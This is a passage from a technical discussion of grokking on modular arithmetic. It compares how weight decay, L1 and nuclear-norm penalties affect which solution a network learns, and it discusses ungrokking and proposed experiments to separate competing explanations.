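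Finding a few dominant frequencies does not show which algorithm a network learned, though. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* cites Zhong and colleagues, who found two algorithms for modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza", that both use periodic features. Its own tiny transformer generalized without placing the digits on a clean circle. A stronger test would measure how well the cosine formula accounts for the logits, as Nanda and colleagues did for their network trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues do not report this measurement for their network.

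Manir and Rupa use another measure, the share of the input weights' Fourier energy in the five strongest frequencies. It was 98.5% in a transformer, and 75% and 76% in two perceptrons with different activation functions. One perceptron took three times as long to grok as the other, so networks can reach a similar concentration at very different speeds. Repeating the measurement on otherwise identical networks with and without decay would show whether decay changes this part of the solution.

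Weight decay can change the solution a network reaches by changing how it implements a rule, even when the rule stays the same. Sager and colleagues changed how many neurons took part by rescaling the decay for each one, and found the same periodic algorithm in all their networks that grokked modular addition. The number of neurons still mattered in practice, because networks with the more concentrated circuit later learned subtraction more than twice as fast.

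### Measuring efficiency with and without decay

The selection account depends on how much norm each solution needs. The normalized margin is the right measure of this because networks trained without decay usually have both larger weights and larger logits. Suppose a perceptron with three layers of weights and no biases has a smallest margin of 10 at norm 20 after training with decay, and 60 at norm 40 after training without it. Halving the second network's weights would bring its norm to 20 and its margin to 60/8 = 7.5, so it is less efficient than the first, even though its unnormalized margin is six times larger.

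If networks trained without decay were just as efficient, decay would seem mainly to help networks reach the same solution sooner. If they remained less efficient even after long training in accurate arithmetic, decay would be changing which solution they reach. The comparison should use the same loss, data and architecture, and measure the memorizing and generalizing parts of the logits separately, because a leftover memorizing circuit would make the general rule look less efficient than it is.

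Weight that has no effect creates a similar problem. Sager and colleagues measure one form of it with q, the norm of the weights along directions that do not affect the training outputs. In the earlier example with two weights, q is 1.41 for the solution (0, 2) and 0 for (1, 1), the only solution that adds correctly.

As in that example, the loss gradient has no component along these directions, so if they stay fixed, only weight decay can shrink q under gradient flow.

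Sager and colleagues measured q at epoch 300 of 15,000 in their nine configurations, when all 27 networks had fitted the training set and had zero test accuracy. The networks that later grokked had q of at most 22.0, while those that never did had q of at least 27.7. At that point, the location of the norm separated the two groups, but its total size did not.

Those configurations used different learning rules, so the rule could explain the separation. To check, they used a single rule, ordinary backpropagation with Adam and an L2 penalty, and varied λ, with five random starts for each value.

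| λ | q at epoch 300 | q at epoch 750 | Networks that grokked | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 5 of 5 | 99.5% |
| 0.0003 | 25.0 | 13.4 | 5 of 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 5 of 5 | 99.1% |
| 0.003 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 5 of 5 | 99.6% |

Final accuracy hardly changed over a 30-fold range of λ, but networks without decay got every test pair wrong. The networks with λ = 0.0001 grokked even though their q at epoch 300 was higher than that of some networks that never grokked under other rules, so no single early value of q predicts grokking.

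The results fit the selection account well, because decay removes weight that the training data do not need, as it does in the two-weight example. They are harder to explain through smaller logits, since removing this weight does not directly change the training logits. But removing it shortens the weight vector, so each step changes the vector's direction more, and the step-size version of the range account could still explain part of the benefit. The runs at λ = 0 might also have generalized if trained for more than 15,000 epochs.

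### Penalties that prefer other solutions

A more direct way to test whether weight decay affects which solution is reached is to replace it with penalties that favor different solutions. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) compared weight decay with two such penalties. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and favors sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. A nuclear-norm penalty adds up the singular values of a weight matrix and favors low-rank solutions.

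The choice of penalty can affect whether a model learns the true rule. Suppose a linear model has to satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the true rule is (1, 0). A small amount of weight decay leads to (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. An L1 penalty finds the true rule, because (1, 0) is the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Notsawo and colleagues found the same contrast when recovering 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and recovered the numbers much later. With weight decay alone, the error on the unknown numbers also changed abruptly, but the model settled on a wrong solution. They prove that this solution generally cannot match the true one when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, so more training would not have helped. The task used squared loss,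 so the difference cannot come from the softmax.

They also prove that, for a broad class of penalties, reaching a low penalty after fitting the data takes a number of steps of order 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of the penalty. The theorem requires the training loss to fall quickly enough near the starting weights. L1 penalties and weight decay can thus take similar times to reach different solutions, so timing is poor evidence of which solution training reaches.

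On addition modulo 97, perceptrons grokked with all three penalties. Under the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm grew while test accuracy improved. Weights that implement the general rule may have low values of all three penalties, in which case selection would explain the result. Alternatively, any penalty might work as long as it keeps the logits in a useful range, which would favor the range account. Notsawo and colleagues did not measure the logit margins, which could distinguish these explanations.

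Transformers behave differently. Nanda and colleagues never saw them grok with an L1 penalty. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be too weak to stop the logits from growing. Scaling up a network changes its large weights most, but an L1 penalty shrinks large and small weights by the same amount. Weight decay shrinks larger weights more, so it directly opposes the scaling.

### The argument from ungrokking

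Ungrokking is the hardest result to explain if weight decay only keeps learning going. The networks that Varma and colleagues retrained already had a general rule that fitted all their remaining data, yet they lost it.

The best reply is that returning to memorizing lowered the training loss itself, apart from any penalty. The toy model with two circuits and κ = 1 shows how this can happen when the training set is so small that memorizing needs only half as much norm as the general rule. If the squared norm is fixed at 80 and there is no penalty, the general circuit alone gives a total logit of 8.9, the memorizing circuit alone gives 17.9, and the best mixture gives 20, with 16 coming from the memorizing circuit. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by going back to memorizing. Decay would only have to keep the norm limited and the gradient large enough for this difference to matter.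 This also explains why the transition came at the same subset size for every λ, since the comparison between the circuits does not depend on λ.

This answers the objection for the range account but not for the strict rounding account. If the norm could grow freely, the network could get larger logits by scaling up the general rule it already had, and the pull towards memorizing would be much weaker. Efficiency matters so much because the norm is limited. The reply therefore relies on the main idea of the efficiency theory, that the network moves to whichever circuit gives larger logits for its norm. It is still disputed whether decay has to penalize the less efficient circuit directly.

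Retraining networks on a small subset with ⊥Grad and no decay would test this. ⊥Grad limits the growth of the norm without penalizing it, so if those networks lost the general rule as quickly as networks with decay, the direct penalty would not be necessary. A second group could use ordinary AdamW with λ = 0 and the corrected cross-entropy, to show how fast the rule disappears when neither a limit on the norm nor rounding error restricts training. Both groups would need controls that keep the full addition table, to separate the effects of reducing the data and removing decay. In Xu's parentheses task, removing decay without reducing the data lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.
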